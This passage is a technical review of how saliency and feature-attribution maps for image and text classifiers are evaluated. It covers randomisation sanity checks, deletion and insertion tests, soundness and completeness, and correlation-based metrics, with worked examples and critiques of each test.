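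Sundararajan and Taly then recomputed the correlation on only the nonblack pixels of 50 MNIST images. It dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, but levelled off at about 0.4 instead of 0. This is because integrated gradients, with a black reference input, multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness, so brighter pixels tend to get larger absolute scores from any network. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.424. With signs and all pixels included, the correlation fell to 0.

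They also drew the maps with separate colours for positive and negative scores. In these maps, parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative as the weights became random, and whole strokes broke into disjointed pieces. The scores also added up to less and less, as completeness requires when the class score falls. An ordinary saliency map hides this decrease because the software rescales each map to its own range.

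In *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo and colleagues also found that the signed correlation falls to zero, but the bird stayed visible in the randomised maps, and people look at the maps rather than at rank correlations. The SSIM and HOG scores also stayed high, and they were computed without taking absolute values, so the loss of signs cannot fully explain why the original and randomised maps looked similar. Integrated gradients does respond to the weights, though, when measured by the signed correlation. These points do not answer the criticism of guided backpropagation, which Sundararajan and Taly did not discuss. Sundararajan and Taly also state that they have not shown any attribution method to be trustworthy.

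Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the remaining similarity comes from multiplying by the input. They computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascading randomisation onwards, and their SSIM was almost half that of the full method. They recommend that users look at both versions. Without the factor, though, the scores no longer add up to f(x) − f(x′).

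### Whether the task decides the result

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. Both versions of integrated gradients changed completely, with a median cosine similarity near zero. BERT represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long vector, and the software adds up the scores within each vector to get one score per token. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so multiplying by the input has little visible effect on the token scores.

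They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. Part of this difference may come from the choice of measure, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Their Spearman correlations were close to zero from the first step for images as well. The experiments are small, with averages over at most ten inputs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues more generally that the task itself can make the maps for a trained and a random network look alike, even if the attribution method is perfectly faithful to both. An MNIST image contains only a digit, which a trained network should respond to and a random network may well respond to too. ImageNet photographs raise the same worry, because most show one centred object.

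They put this in the form of a causal graph with four variables. T is the task (a distribution of images and labels), X is the image, M records whether the network is trained or random, and S is the resulting map. Arrows run from X and M to S, because the map depends on the image and the network, and from T to both M and X, because the task supplies the training data and the test images. This leaves a second route between M and S, M ← T → X → S, which makes the task a confounder. The standard correction is to compare the maps within each task and then average over tasks:

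Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here M_t is the network trained on task t and M′ is the random one. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks.

Calling the task a "confounder" may be too strong, because it doesn't influence the experimenter's choice between the trained and the random network. But it affects the trained weights, so the effect of training on the map varies from task to task. Whether or not the task is a confounder, a result on MNIST may not carry over to other data, which is Yona and Greenfeld's practical point.

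For the half-digit task, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST image with probability 1/2 and trained a network to detect the deletion. An intact digit could come from this task or from ordinary digit recognition. If the two tasks are equally likely, the weights in the formula are 1/3 for the half-digit task and 2/3 for digit recognition. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the maps is about zero on digit recognition but clearly visible on the half-digit task, so Λ(x) is not zero and the method passes.

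Two more tasks put several objects in one image. In the first, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. In the second, they paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes, with 77% accuracy. In their examples, the trained networks' maps highlight the object that determines the label, while the maps for a random ResNet-18 and for one without the extra training highlight both pictures. This held for plain gradients and for guided backpropagation.

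A defender of the original test can accept all of this and still reject guided backpropagation. Unless changes cancel out, Λ(x) is nonzero if the map changes on a single task, which is a very weak requirement. Yona and Greenfeld also designed the tasks so that the early layers of a trained network would differ from those of a random one. Nie and colleagues had already found that guided backpropagation responds to trained convolutional layers, but objected that it hardly responds to the layers above or to the choice of class. The new tasks don't isolate either of these. The evidence also consists of example maps compared by eye. Yona and Greenfeld concede that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to tell existing methods apart.

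### A conflict with occlusion tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation tests disagree with tests that change the input instead of the model. The two should roughly agree if randomisation tests measured faithfulness. They ran both kinds of test on three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) with 1,000 images. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In an occlusion test, which blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest and recorded the fall in the class score, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat those three methods.

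Binder and colleagues attribute the conflict to flaws in the randomisation test, which the next two subsections describe. But a good occlusion score does not show that guided backpropagation explains the chosen class. Guided backpropagation maps thin out the background and keep the object's edges, and blurring the main object of a photograph will lower the class score whether or not the map is related to the class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring also produces unnatural images and that the result depends on how one alters them. They add that randomisation has a similar problem, because it produces a model that nobody would deploy.

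### Noise passes the test

The first flaw is in the similarity measures. One factor of the SSIM formula is (2σ_AB + c₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂), where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps A and B. Binder and colleagues prove that if the means and variances are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when σ_AB = 0, and is then at most c₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂). If both maps have a variance of 0.05 and c₂ is 0.0009, a common value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, this bound is below 0.01. Independent random noise scores this low even though it explains nothing. A method whose maps keep a correlation of 0.3 after randomisation, with equal means, would score about 0.31 and look much worse.

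Changing the similarity measure doesn't help much. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for the Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps after scaling. For two unrelated maps with means near zero, that squared difference is 2, and the values they measured for plain gradients and integrated gradients were close to 2. The gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to fluctuate almost like noise from one input to the next. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the method tracks the weights or its maps are just noisy. Tuning an attribution method to do well on this test could select for noise.

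Smooth maps have the opposite problem with some measures. The maps (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) rank three pixels in reverse order, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99 because all the scores are positive and nearly equal. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image classifier with a built-in attribution map. After full randomisation, the map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the rank correlation between image patches turned negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The map therefore fails the randomisation test badly if similarity is measured by cosine, but passes on the other two measures.

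*Playing the network backward* (2026) adjusts the test by leaving out SSIM, because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and reporting HOGs and the Spearman correlation of absolute values. This avoids the problem with SSIM but brings back the sign problem, and Binder and colleagues' noise result also applies to the Spearman correlation. In the paper's tests, LIME and an estimator of Shapley values produced constant maps because the randomised network's output no longer depended on the image regions. The paper assigned these maps a similarity of 0 by convention. That seems reasonable, since a constant map is correct for a constant output, but it means these scores were not measured.

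### Structure that survives randomisation

The second flaw concerns the randomisation itself. When it starts at the output, the lower layers stay trained until the last steps, and some similarity between the maps is then correct. Binder and colleagues write the network as

f(x, θ_R) = g(φ(x), θ_R)

where φ stands for the lower layers, which are still trained, and g for the upper layers with random weights θ_R. If φ does not respond to pixel xᵢ, then f cannot respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful method must give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation, and these shared zeros raise the similarity. Only a less faithful map, for example one with added noise, could score better.

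They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest five times. In the LRP maps, a lake surface and a patch of grass stayed irrelevant every time, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball stayed visible. Maps computed from the twelfth layer's activations, without any classifier on top, showed much the same pattern.

A similar argument applies to networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back afterwards. If one randomises a single layer, the output is approximately A(x; θ_R) + B(x), where A is the part that went through the random layer and B is the part that went around it. For an attribution method with the linearity property, the map is also a sum of a part for A and a part for B, and the part for B should not change. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the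 scores of the 1,000 classes before and after were still strongly correlated. The LRP map barely changed, which was the right result because the model had changed so little.

Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives a group X_L of strong activations and a group X_S of weak ones, and each strong activation is at least K times as large as every weak one. The new weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total equals or exceeds it is at most

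P(Z ≥ K) = 1/2 − (1/π)·arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(|X_S| / |X_L|)

where Z follows a Cauchy distribution with scale γ. The Cauchy distribution comes in because each total is normally distributed, and the ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero is Cauchy. For groups of equal size and K = 10, the bound is about 3%. If there are a hundred weak activations for every strong one, it rises to 25%. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three classifiers and found them to be low.

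The theorem covers a single unit, and the extension to whole networks is based on examples. Going from activations to maps also requires a method that gives larger scores to inputs with larger positive contributions. Gradient times input, Shapley values and a version of LRP do this, but the plain gradient does not, because its score for an input to a single unit depends on the weight and not on the activation. This may be another reason gradient maps change so readily.

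These arguments justify some similarity between maps when a network is only partly randomised. They are much weaker once every layer is random, because no trained φ is left. They also give no reason to expect a map to stay identical, as the guided backpropagation maps did when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score should be used only to check whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank methods. Sarpong and Commey similarly call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues also suggest scoring only the pixels that the lower layers respond to, or leaving out the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They admit that these refinements would have to be designed for each architecture, whereas the original test works on any network.

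### Averaging out the noise

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the test and tried to repair it. Their first revision, smooth MPRT, makes N copies of the input with random noise added, computes a map for each copy, and compares the average maps:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ , (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ )

Here eᵢ is the trained network's map for copy i, êᵢ is the randomised network's map for the same copy, and ρ is a similarity measure (they use SSIM). They recommend N = 50 because the results changed little with up to 300 copies.

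Smoothing considerably raised the similarity scores of plain gradients and SmoothGrad and barely affected guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, as one would expect if noise had been helping the gradient methods. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, then noise explains only about a tenth of the gap. Hedström and colleagues also point out that noisiness is arguably a property of the attribution method, so removing it before the test may give an unrepresentative result. Averaging a plain gradient over noisy copies in effect produces SmoothGrad, and a user who looks at unsmoothed maps learns little from SmoothGrad's score.

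They ran smooth MPRT from the input layer upwards, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, so that no trained lower layers would remain. In a separate comparison of top-down and bottom-up randomisation, model accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in both directions. With bottom-up randomisation, however, every attribution method did better, the differences between methods shrank, and guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP no longer seemed almost unaffected by the weights. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

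The result of a randomisation test can depend heavily on how the layers are randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method for explaining the distance a model computes between two inputs. At the fourth layer, the Spearman correlation with the original map was 0.02 when layers were randomised from the top, −0.18 when they were randomised from the bottom, and 0.92 when only that layer was randomised.

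Sixt and colleagues objected to positive-only rules because the upper layers, which separate one class from another, hardly affect the map. Bottom-up randomisation rules out Binder and colleagues' explanation for similar maps, but it cannot detect this fault. Randomising the first layer disrupts everything above it, so a map can change completely even if the method ignores the upper layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) instead randomises only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16, and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic because of the test's known shortcomings.

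### Entropy instead of similarity

The other revision, efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into B bins and computes the entropy of the histogram:

ξ(e) = −Σᵢ pᵢ·log(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the fraction of scores in bin i. The entropy is zero if all scores fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly over the bins. The result of the test is the relative rise after randomising the whole network:

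q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

If 90% of the pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33 (with natural logarithms). If the split becomes even after randomisation, the entropy rises to 0.69 and q is about 1.1. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. The test is called "efficient" because it needs only two maps per input.

They reason that a fully random network is less certain of its output, so a faithful map should become less informative, which they measure as a rise in entropy. The weak part of this argument is the assumption that a less certain output leads to a more even histogram. In the four-pixel linear model, the plain gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.8, −0.3) with trained weights and (−0.1, 0.6, −0.4, 0.7) with random ones. With bins narrow enough to separate the values, both maps have the same entropy, log 4, so q is 0. Yet the gradient is exactly right for both models,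 and the maps rank the pixels in opposite order. The histogram doesn't record where in the image the scores are, so a map that moved from the wolf to the snow without changing its distribution of scores would also get 0.

Entropy can also rise for the wrong reason. According to Nie and colleagues, guided backpropagation approximately copies the input image when the network is random, while trained convolutional layers remove some of the background. Full randomisation would therefore restore the background and spread the scores over more bins. This might explain why guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad under efficient MPRT, the reverse of the original finding, but Hedström and colleagues did not test this.

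Hedström and colleagues included maps of uniform noise as a random control. The noise ranked lower under efficient MPRT than under the original test, which is an improvement, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still ranked below it by small margins. No method ranked first across all four combinations of network and dataset. All the methods' maps changed to some degree under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues count every method as passing the yes-or-no test, which requires only some change.

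To compare the tests, they measured whether each test's scores and rankings stay stable under small disturbances to the inputs or weights and react to large ones. The revised tests had the highest average in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, efficient MPRT in nine and smooth MPRT in seven. These best scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, where a perfect test would score 1, and many of the differences from the original test were within the margin of error. The comparison also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a test can be perfectly consistent even if it ignores where the attribution scores are.

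## Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests leave the trained model alone and change the input. The deletion test has four steps.

1. Rank the features by attribution score, highest first.
2. Put a replacement value, such as black, in place of the top-ranked feature (or the top batch of features) and run the model.
3. Continue down the ranking, keeping the earlier replacements, and record the output after every step.
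4. Plot the outputs against the share of features removed. This is the deletion curve, and the area under it is the score. A good map makes the output fall early, so a smaller area is better.

The insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the original features in the same order, most important first. A good map makes the output rise early, so a larger area is better.

### From flipped pixels to areas under curves

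The procedure grew out of an experiment on handwritten digits by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They computed LRP maps for a network with 99.2% accuracy, then flipped pixels in order of their scores by multiplying each pixel's value by −1, which swapped white (−1) and black (1). Flipping the highest-scoring pixels made the prediction for the correct digit fall sharply, while flipping those with scores closest to zero lowered it only very slowly.

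They also tested negative scores. For images of a 3, they computed the map for the class "8" and flipped the pixels that counted most against it. After some of these flips, the network classified the 3 as an 8. The same procedure worked less well for turning a 4 into a 9. The result looked like a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

Many of the high-scoring pixels were outside the digit. For instance, the blank area to the left of a 3 is evidence that the digit is not an 8. When Bach and colleagues flipped only such background pixels, the prediction still fell fast, so they did not grade maps by how well they match the outline of the digit.

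Digits are a favourable case for this test. Nearly every pixel is close to black or white, so flipping it is an obvious way to destroy its information. The network had also trained on images with 10% random black and white noise, so images with a few flipped pixels resembled its training data. Pixels in photographs have no such opposite, and Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road.

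Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs and called it region perturbation. It replaces whole regions of the image, in the order of their scores, with random noise. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

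where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps. One then averages over many images. AOPC measures how far the output has fallen rather than how much of it is left, so a higher value is better. On three large collections of photographs, LRP beat a gradient-based method and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. Several of the researchers had also developed LRP.

Removing the highest-scoring features first is called most relevant first (MoRF). Samek and colleagues also used the reverse order, least relevant first (LeRF), where the output should stay high for as long as possible. The area between the two curves combines both results in one number.

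The evaluator chooses how many steps to include. According to Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, the original test removed at most 15% of the pixels, which limits how far the image drifts from normal ones. In *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021), AOPC rose for the first 10 to 20 steps and then dipped. The paper attributes the dip to less important pixels, which contribute smaller drops and dilute the average. But the formula measures every drop from the original image's score, so the average can only dip if the class score recovers as more pixels are removed. Such a recovery suggests that the model is responding to the replacement pixels or that some of the removed pixels had counted against the class.

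Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) named the "deletion" and "insertion" tests in *RISE*. They wanted a test that did not depend on human-drawn bounding boxes. Both tests plot the class probability against the share of pixels removed or restored. They replaced removed pixels with a constant value, but started the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites one of their examples, in which covering about 4% of the pixels changed the classification.

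The tests also work for outputs other than a class probability. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) tracks how closely the detections in the altered image match the one being explained. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* extends the tests to models that predict a quantity, such as a price. In these models, a feature may be important because it keeps the prediction low, so removing it would raise the prediction.

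Even for a classifier, the probability of one class can be misleading, because it also falls when another class becomes more likely. Gevaert and colleagues therefore propose counting how many features one must remove before the predicted class changes. They also describe a version, IROF, that removes whole segments of an image instead of pixels. Pixel deletion may favor a method that finds a few pixels with an unusually strong effect, while IROF may favor one that finds the right regions.

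### The curves of the three-feature model

The model f = 0.6·min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4·x₃ is small enough to work out every curve. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the replacement value is 0. With outputs f₀, f₁, f₂ and f₃, starting before the first step, the trapezoid rule gives the area

(1/3) · [(f₀ + f₁)/2 + (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2]

Since x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, the six possible orders reduce to three cases.

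| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.567 | 0, 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.633 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.633 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.567 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.700 | 0, 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.700 |

The order 1, 3, 2 is best on insertion and worst on deletion. AOPC ranks the orders the same way as the deletion area, with values of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 from top to bottom.

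The conflict arises because x₁ and x₂ are redundant. In the deletion test, removing x₁ first has no effect, and removing x₃ next leaves the output at 0.6 until x₂ is removed too. In the insertion test, x₁ alone contributes 0.6, more than x₃ does, and adding x₃ next brings the output to 1. The order 1, 3, 2 adds the redundant x₂ last, so its lack of effect does not lower the insertion score.

Insertion tests whether features are sufficient, and deletion tests whether they are necessary. Covert and Lee (2022), in the university lecture *Evaluating XAI*, describe a set of features as sufficient if the model still predicts the class with only those features present, and necessary if the prediction collapses without them. In the three-feature model, x₁ and x₃ together are sufficient because they give the full output of 1, but removing both still leaves an output of 0.6. Removing x₁ and x₂ lowers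 the output more than removing any other pair, but keeping only those two gives just 0.6. Sufficiency is relevant to a bank that wants to know which data it needs to collect, while necessity is relevant to someone who wants to know what would overturn a decision.

The gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all rank x₃ first and tie x₁ and x₂, so all four score 0.567 on deletion and 0.633 on insertion. The average over all six orders is 0.633 on both tests. The ranking with the best deletion score is therefore no better than a random control on insertion.

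No method that gives interchangeable features equal scores can reliably get the best insertion score here, because the best order puts x₃ between x₁ and x₂. Scoring each feature by what it is worth alone gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) and so the order 1, 2, 3, which is the worst of the three on insertion. An order scores well on this test when each feature adds something to those already present, which is not the same as listing the features that matter.

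### How the two tests relate

As Gevaert and colleagues point out, inserting the k most important features is the same as removing all the others, so an insertion test is a deletion test in LeRF order. If both tests use the same replacement value and the trapezoid rule, the areas under their curves are equal. For the order 3, 1, 2, removing x₂, then x₁, then x₃ gives the outputs 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. The area is 0.633, the same as for insertion. The equality fails for the original RISE tests because they use a blurred image for insertion and a constant for deletion.

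Some papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. If both tests use the same replacement value, a random ranking scores 0 on average for any model, which makes the difference easier to interpret than either area alone. But combining the tests hides the conflict between them. The order 1, 3, 2 also scores 0, although it is the best possible answer to the sufficiency question.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the original image, while insertion starts from a black one. That is a good reason to trust the early steps of the deletion curve. But if deletion continues until the image is blank, it ends where insertion started, and the area under the curve weights the late steps as heavily as the early ones. Stopping after deleting 15% of the image would fit the argument better.

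The tests also favor different shapes of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* introduces an attribution method that scores the cells of a grid, so a finer grid gives a sharper map. In its experiments, going from the coarsest grid to the finest improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340. Deletion guided by a sharp map removes the decisive spot at once, whereas insertion guided by a spread-out map restores more of the surrounding evidence. The paper uses this difference to explain why its own method leads on deletion and RISE leads on insertion.

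*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) also found that the insertion and deletion tests ranked different methods first, using 100 ImageNet photographs. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50 against 0.28 for LRP, while LRP had the best deletion score, 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE.

### Soundness and completeness

All these tests use attribution scores only to rank the features. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two maps with the scores (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). The third feature is somewhat more important than the others in the first map and overwhelmingly more important in the second, but the deletion curves are identical because both maps rank the features in the same order.

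Li and colleagues propose two measures that also depend on the size of the scores. Let A be the set of features with a positive attribution score eᵢ, and P the set of features that the model really uses, each with an amount of predictive information φᵢ. Then

soundness = Σ eᵢ over A ∩ P, divided by Σ eᵢ over A

completeness = Σ φᵢ over A ∩ P, divided by Σ φᵢ over P

Soundness is the share of the attribution that falls on features the model uses. Completeness is the share of the predictive information that the map covers. This differs from the completeness property of integrated gradients. A map can be complete but unsound if it spreads its scores over the whole image, or sound but incomplete if it highlights only one relevant pixel.

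Nobody knows P or φ for a real network, so both measures rely on accuracy instead. To estimate soundness, one inserts features in batches, highest scores first, over a whole dataset. If a batch raises accuracy by less than a small threshold, its attribution counts as wasted on useless features. Once accuracy reaches a chosen level, soundness is the share of the inserted attribution that was not wasted. To compare completeness, one removes every feature with a score above some value t and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall means the map covered more of what the model uses. The algorithms fill the gaps with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels.

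These procedures assume that a set of features that gives lower accuracy than another also contains less predictive information. Li and colleagues conjecture that this holds for fully trained models, but it can fail when features are redundant. Suppose the output of the three-feature model stands in for accuracy. Alone, x₂ gives 0.6 and x₃ gives 0.4, so under the assumption x₂ contains more information. But x₁ with x₂ gives 0.6 and x₁ with x₃ gives 1, so x₃ would have to contain more, and no fixed amounts of information per feature can satisfy both conditions.

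The soundness algorithm also handles this case poorly. For the scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), it inserts x₁, after which x₂ adds nothing to the output, so the 0.6 given to x₂ counts as wasted and the soundness is 1/1.6, or 0.625. For the scores (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), it inserts x₃ and x₁, reaches the full output and stops, so the soundness is 1. The results differ even though both maps treat x₁ and x₂ alike and neither gives any score to a feature the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's contribution can depend on which others are present, and they insert features in batches to reduce the problem.

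They checked the measures on a linear model with 200 features, for which they knew the correct map. As they had predicted, adding false attribution lowered soundness and removing attribution left it at 1. They had also predicted that removing attribution would lower completeness, but they report that it raised completeness, and still conclude that everything behaved as expected. Either the reported result or the conclusion is presumably a mistake, so the check is more convincing for soundness than for completeness.

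An experiment on VGG-16 altered attribution maps so that the scores changed a lot but their order barely did, then measured the distance between the resulting evaluation curves. The smallest distance between any two curves averaged 0.503 for completeness and 0.183 for soundness, but only 0.019 for deletion. This shows that the two new measures, completeness and soundness, respond to the size of the scores, but not that they respond correctly. Deletion was bound to look insensitive because it uses only the order of the scores.

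Li and colleagues compared six attribution methods, and none came first on both completeness and soundness. Extremal perturbation, which searches for the most influential regions of an image, did well on completeness, and Grad-CAM did well on soundness. Li and colleagues suggest choosing a method by how serious each kind of error would be. A doctor who must not miss any relevant part of a scan would want high completeness, while soundness matters more where a false highlight could do harm.

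### Correlations and squared errors

Other tests compare the scores directly with changes in the output. The simplest is faithfulness correlation, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018. It removes each feature in turn and correlates the drop in output with the feature's score:

r( eᵢ , f(x) − f(x without i) ), over all features i

where r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Ancona and colleagues generalised the idea in the same year. An attribution satisfies their condition, Sensitivity-n, if removing any n features changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores. Gevaert and colleagues note that no attribution method does this for every n, so in practice one measures a correlation over random sets S of n features:

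r( Σ eᵢ over S , f(x) − f(x without S) )

In the three-feature model, increasing n, the number of features removed, from 1 to 2 takes both the gradient and the Shapley values from a perfect score to the worst possible one, and the test doesn't distinguish them at either setting. For n = 1, the drops in output are 0, 0 and 0.4. The gradient's scores (0, 0, 0.4) and the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) both correlate perfectly with these drops, because correlation ignores a constant offset and a change of scale. For n = 2, removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 0.6, while removing either of the other pairs lowers it by 0.4. Both methods give x₁ and x₂ the smallest sum of any pair, so both have a correlation of −1.

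Covert and Lee describe a version that mixes sets of all sizes. If every subset of the three features is equally likely, the correlation is 0.89 for the Shapley values and 0.61 for the gradient's scores. This version distinguishes the two maps, but the correlations depend on the proportions of small and large sets, which are another choice the evaluator has to make.

The score is also noisy on large images, because the usual 100 random sets are a tiny sample of the possible subsets of thousands of pixels. Gevaert and colleagues reduce this noise by removing random sets of segments instead of pixels.

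Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the correlation with a squared error and allows any change to the input, not only removal. Let I be a random vector that one subtracts from the input. Gevaert and colleagues give the formula

infidelity = E[ (β·I·e − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

where I·e is the sum of the products Iᵢeᵢ, E is the average over the random changes, and β = E[I·e·(f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[(I·e)²]. A lower value is better. The factor β rescales each map to fit the outputs as well as possible, so that methods with different units are comparable. One version of the test takes I to be the difference between the image and random noise, and another removes randomly placed squares.

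Suppose the perturbation I always removes the whole input, so that infidelity depends only on whether the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Rescaling by β then gives a perfect infidelity of 0 to every map whose scores do not add up to zero, because it corrects any wrong total. The test therefore no longer checks whether the original scores had the right total.

### Each test has its own best map

For a squared-error test one can calculate the best possible map in advance. It is the solution of a least-squares problem:

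e* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[ I·(f(x) − f(x − I)) ]

provided that the matrix E[I Iᵀ] has an inverse. Apart from the model and the input, this solution depends only on the distribution of I, so whoever chooses the perturbations has already chosen the map that will win. The next table gives the scores that would predict the changes in output of the three-feature model exactly, before any rescaling.

| What the test removes | Scores with zero error | Methods that return them |
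|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | (0, 0, 0.4) | Gradient, occlusion |
| Two features at a time | (0.3, 0.3, 0.1) | None of the four methods |
| x₁ and x₂ as one patch, and x₃ alone | 0.6 shared between x₁ and x₂, and 0.4 for x₃ | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |
| All three features at once | Any scores that add up to 1 | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |

Occlusion scores best on the first test because it computes exactly what the test measures. If the perturbations are tiny, the gradient scores best for any smooth model, because it gives the best linear approximation for small changes. If the test removes random subsets of every size equally often and measures the correlation, the best attribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). LIME returns the same values when it weights all subsets equally, because it and the test then fit the same linear model to the same data.

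The replacement value also affects which method scores best. Covert and Lee note that a test favours methods that remove features in the same way as the test does. When deletion and insertion use zeros, for example, Shapley values computed with zeros beat Shapley values that draw replacements from the dataset. RISE also resembles its own test, since it darkens random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel stays visible. A good score for such a method can be legitimate, but the same score would be harder to achieve for a method that measures something different.

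Covert and Lee conclude that no method is wrong, though some do not fit the user's question, and that a metric makes such a question measurable. The first claim is too generous to guided backpropagation, which hardly responds to the class it is supposed to explain. The second seems right, and it means that ranking methods by deletion area does not show which is most faithful in general.

### Training an explainer on the test

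If a test determines the best map, one can skip the attribution heuristics and optimise the score itself. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, do this with a method called AHA. They train a second neural network, the explainer, to produce maps with a small deletion area and a large insertion area for a given image classifier. The main part of the training loss is

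loss = deletion area − insertion area

A network learns by making small changes that reduce its loss, which is difficult when the loss depends on a ranking. Slightly raising one region's score usually leaves the order and the loss unchanged. When two regions do swap places, the loss jumps. Schinagl and colleagues therefore use a soft ranking, in which a region can be partly inside the top ten. The altered image blends the original with the replacement in the same proportion, so the loss changes smoothly.

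They also had to guard against maps that score well by exploiting quirks of the classifier. They warn that optimising individual pixels could produce such maps, for example with fine patterns that disrupt the classifier's output without being evidence for the class. So they rank regions instead of pixels during training, vary the size and position of the regions, and penalise isolated peaks. These precautions imply that a map can get the best possible score without being a good explanation.

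On 50,000 ImageNet images and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, AHA had a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611, averaged over three replacement values. The strongest competitor, TIS, had 0.142 and 0.638. AHA can also refine a map by taking a few more training steps on the image being explained. After three steps, it had the best results on both tests, at 0.122 and 0.649. Integrated gradients, which does not optimise either test, had 0.186 and 0.554.

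Refined AHA did not lead on every other test. In one, Schinagl and colleagues multiplied the image by the map, which darkened low-scoring pixels, and checked whether the classifier became more confident. It did for 45.6% of the images with TIS and 42.3% with refined AHA. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, refined AHA had a much better deletion area than Grad-CAM (0.158 against 0.275) but a worse insertion area (0.608 against 0.627). This fits the pattern that sharp maps do well on deletion and coarse ones on insertion, even though the training had rewarded doing well on both.

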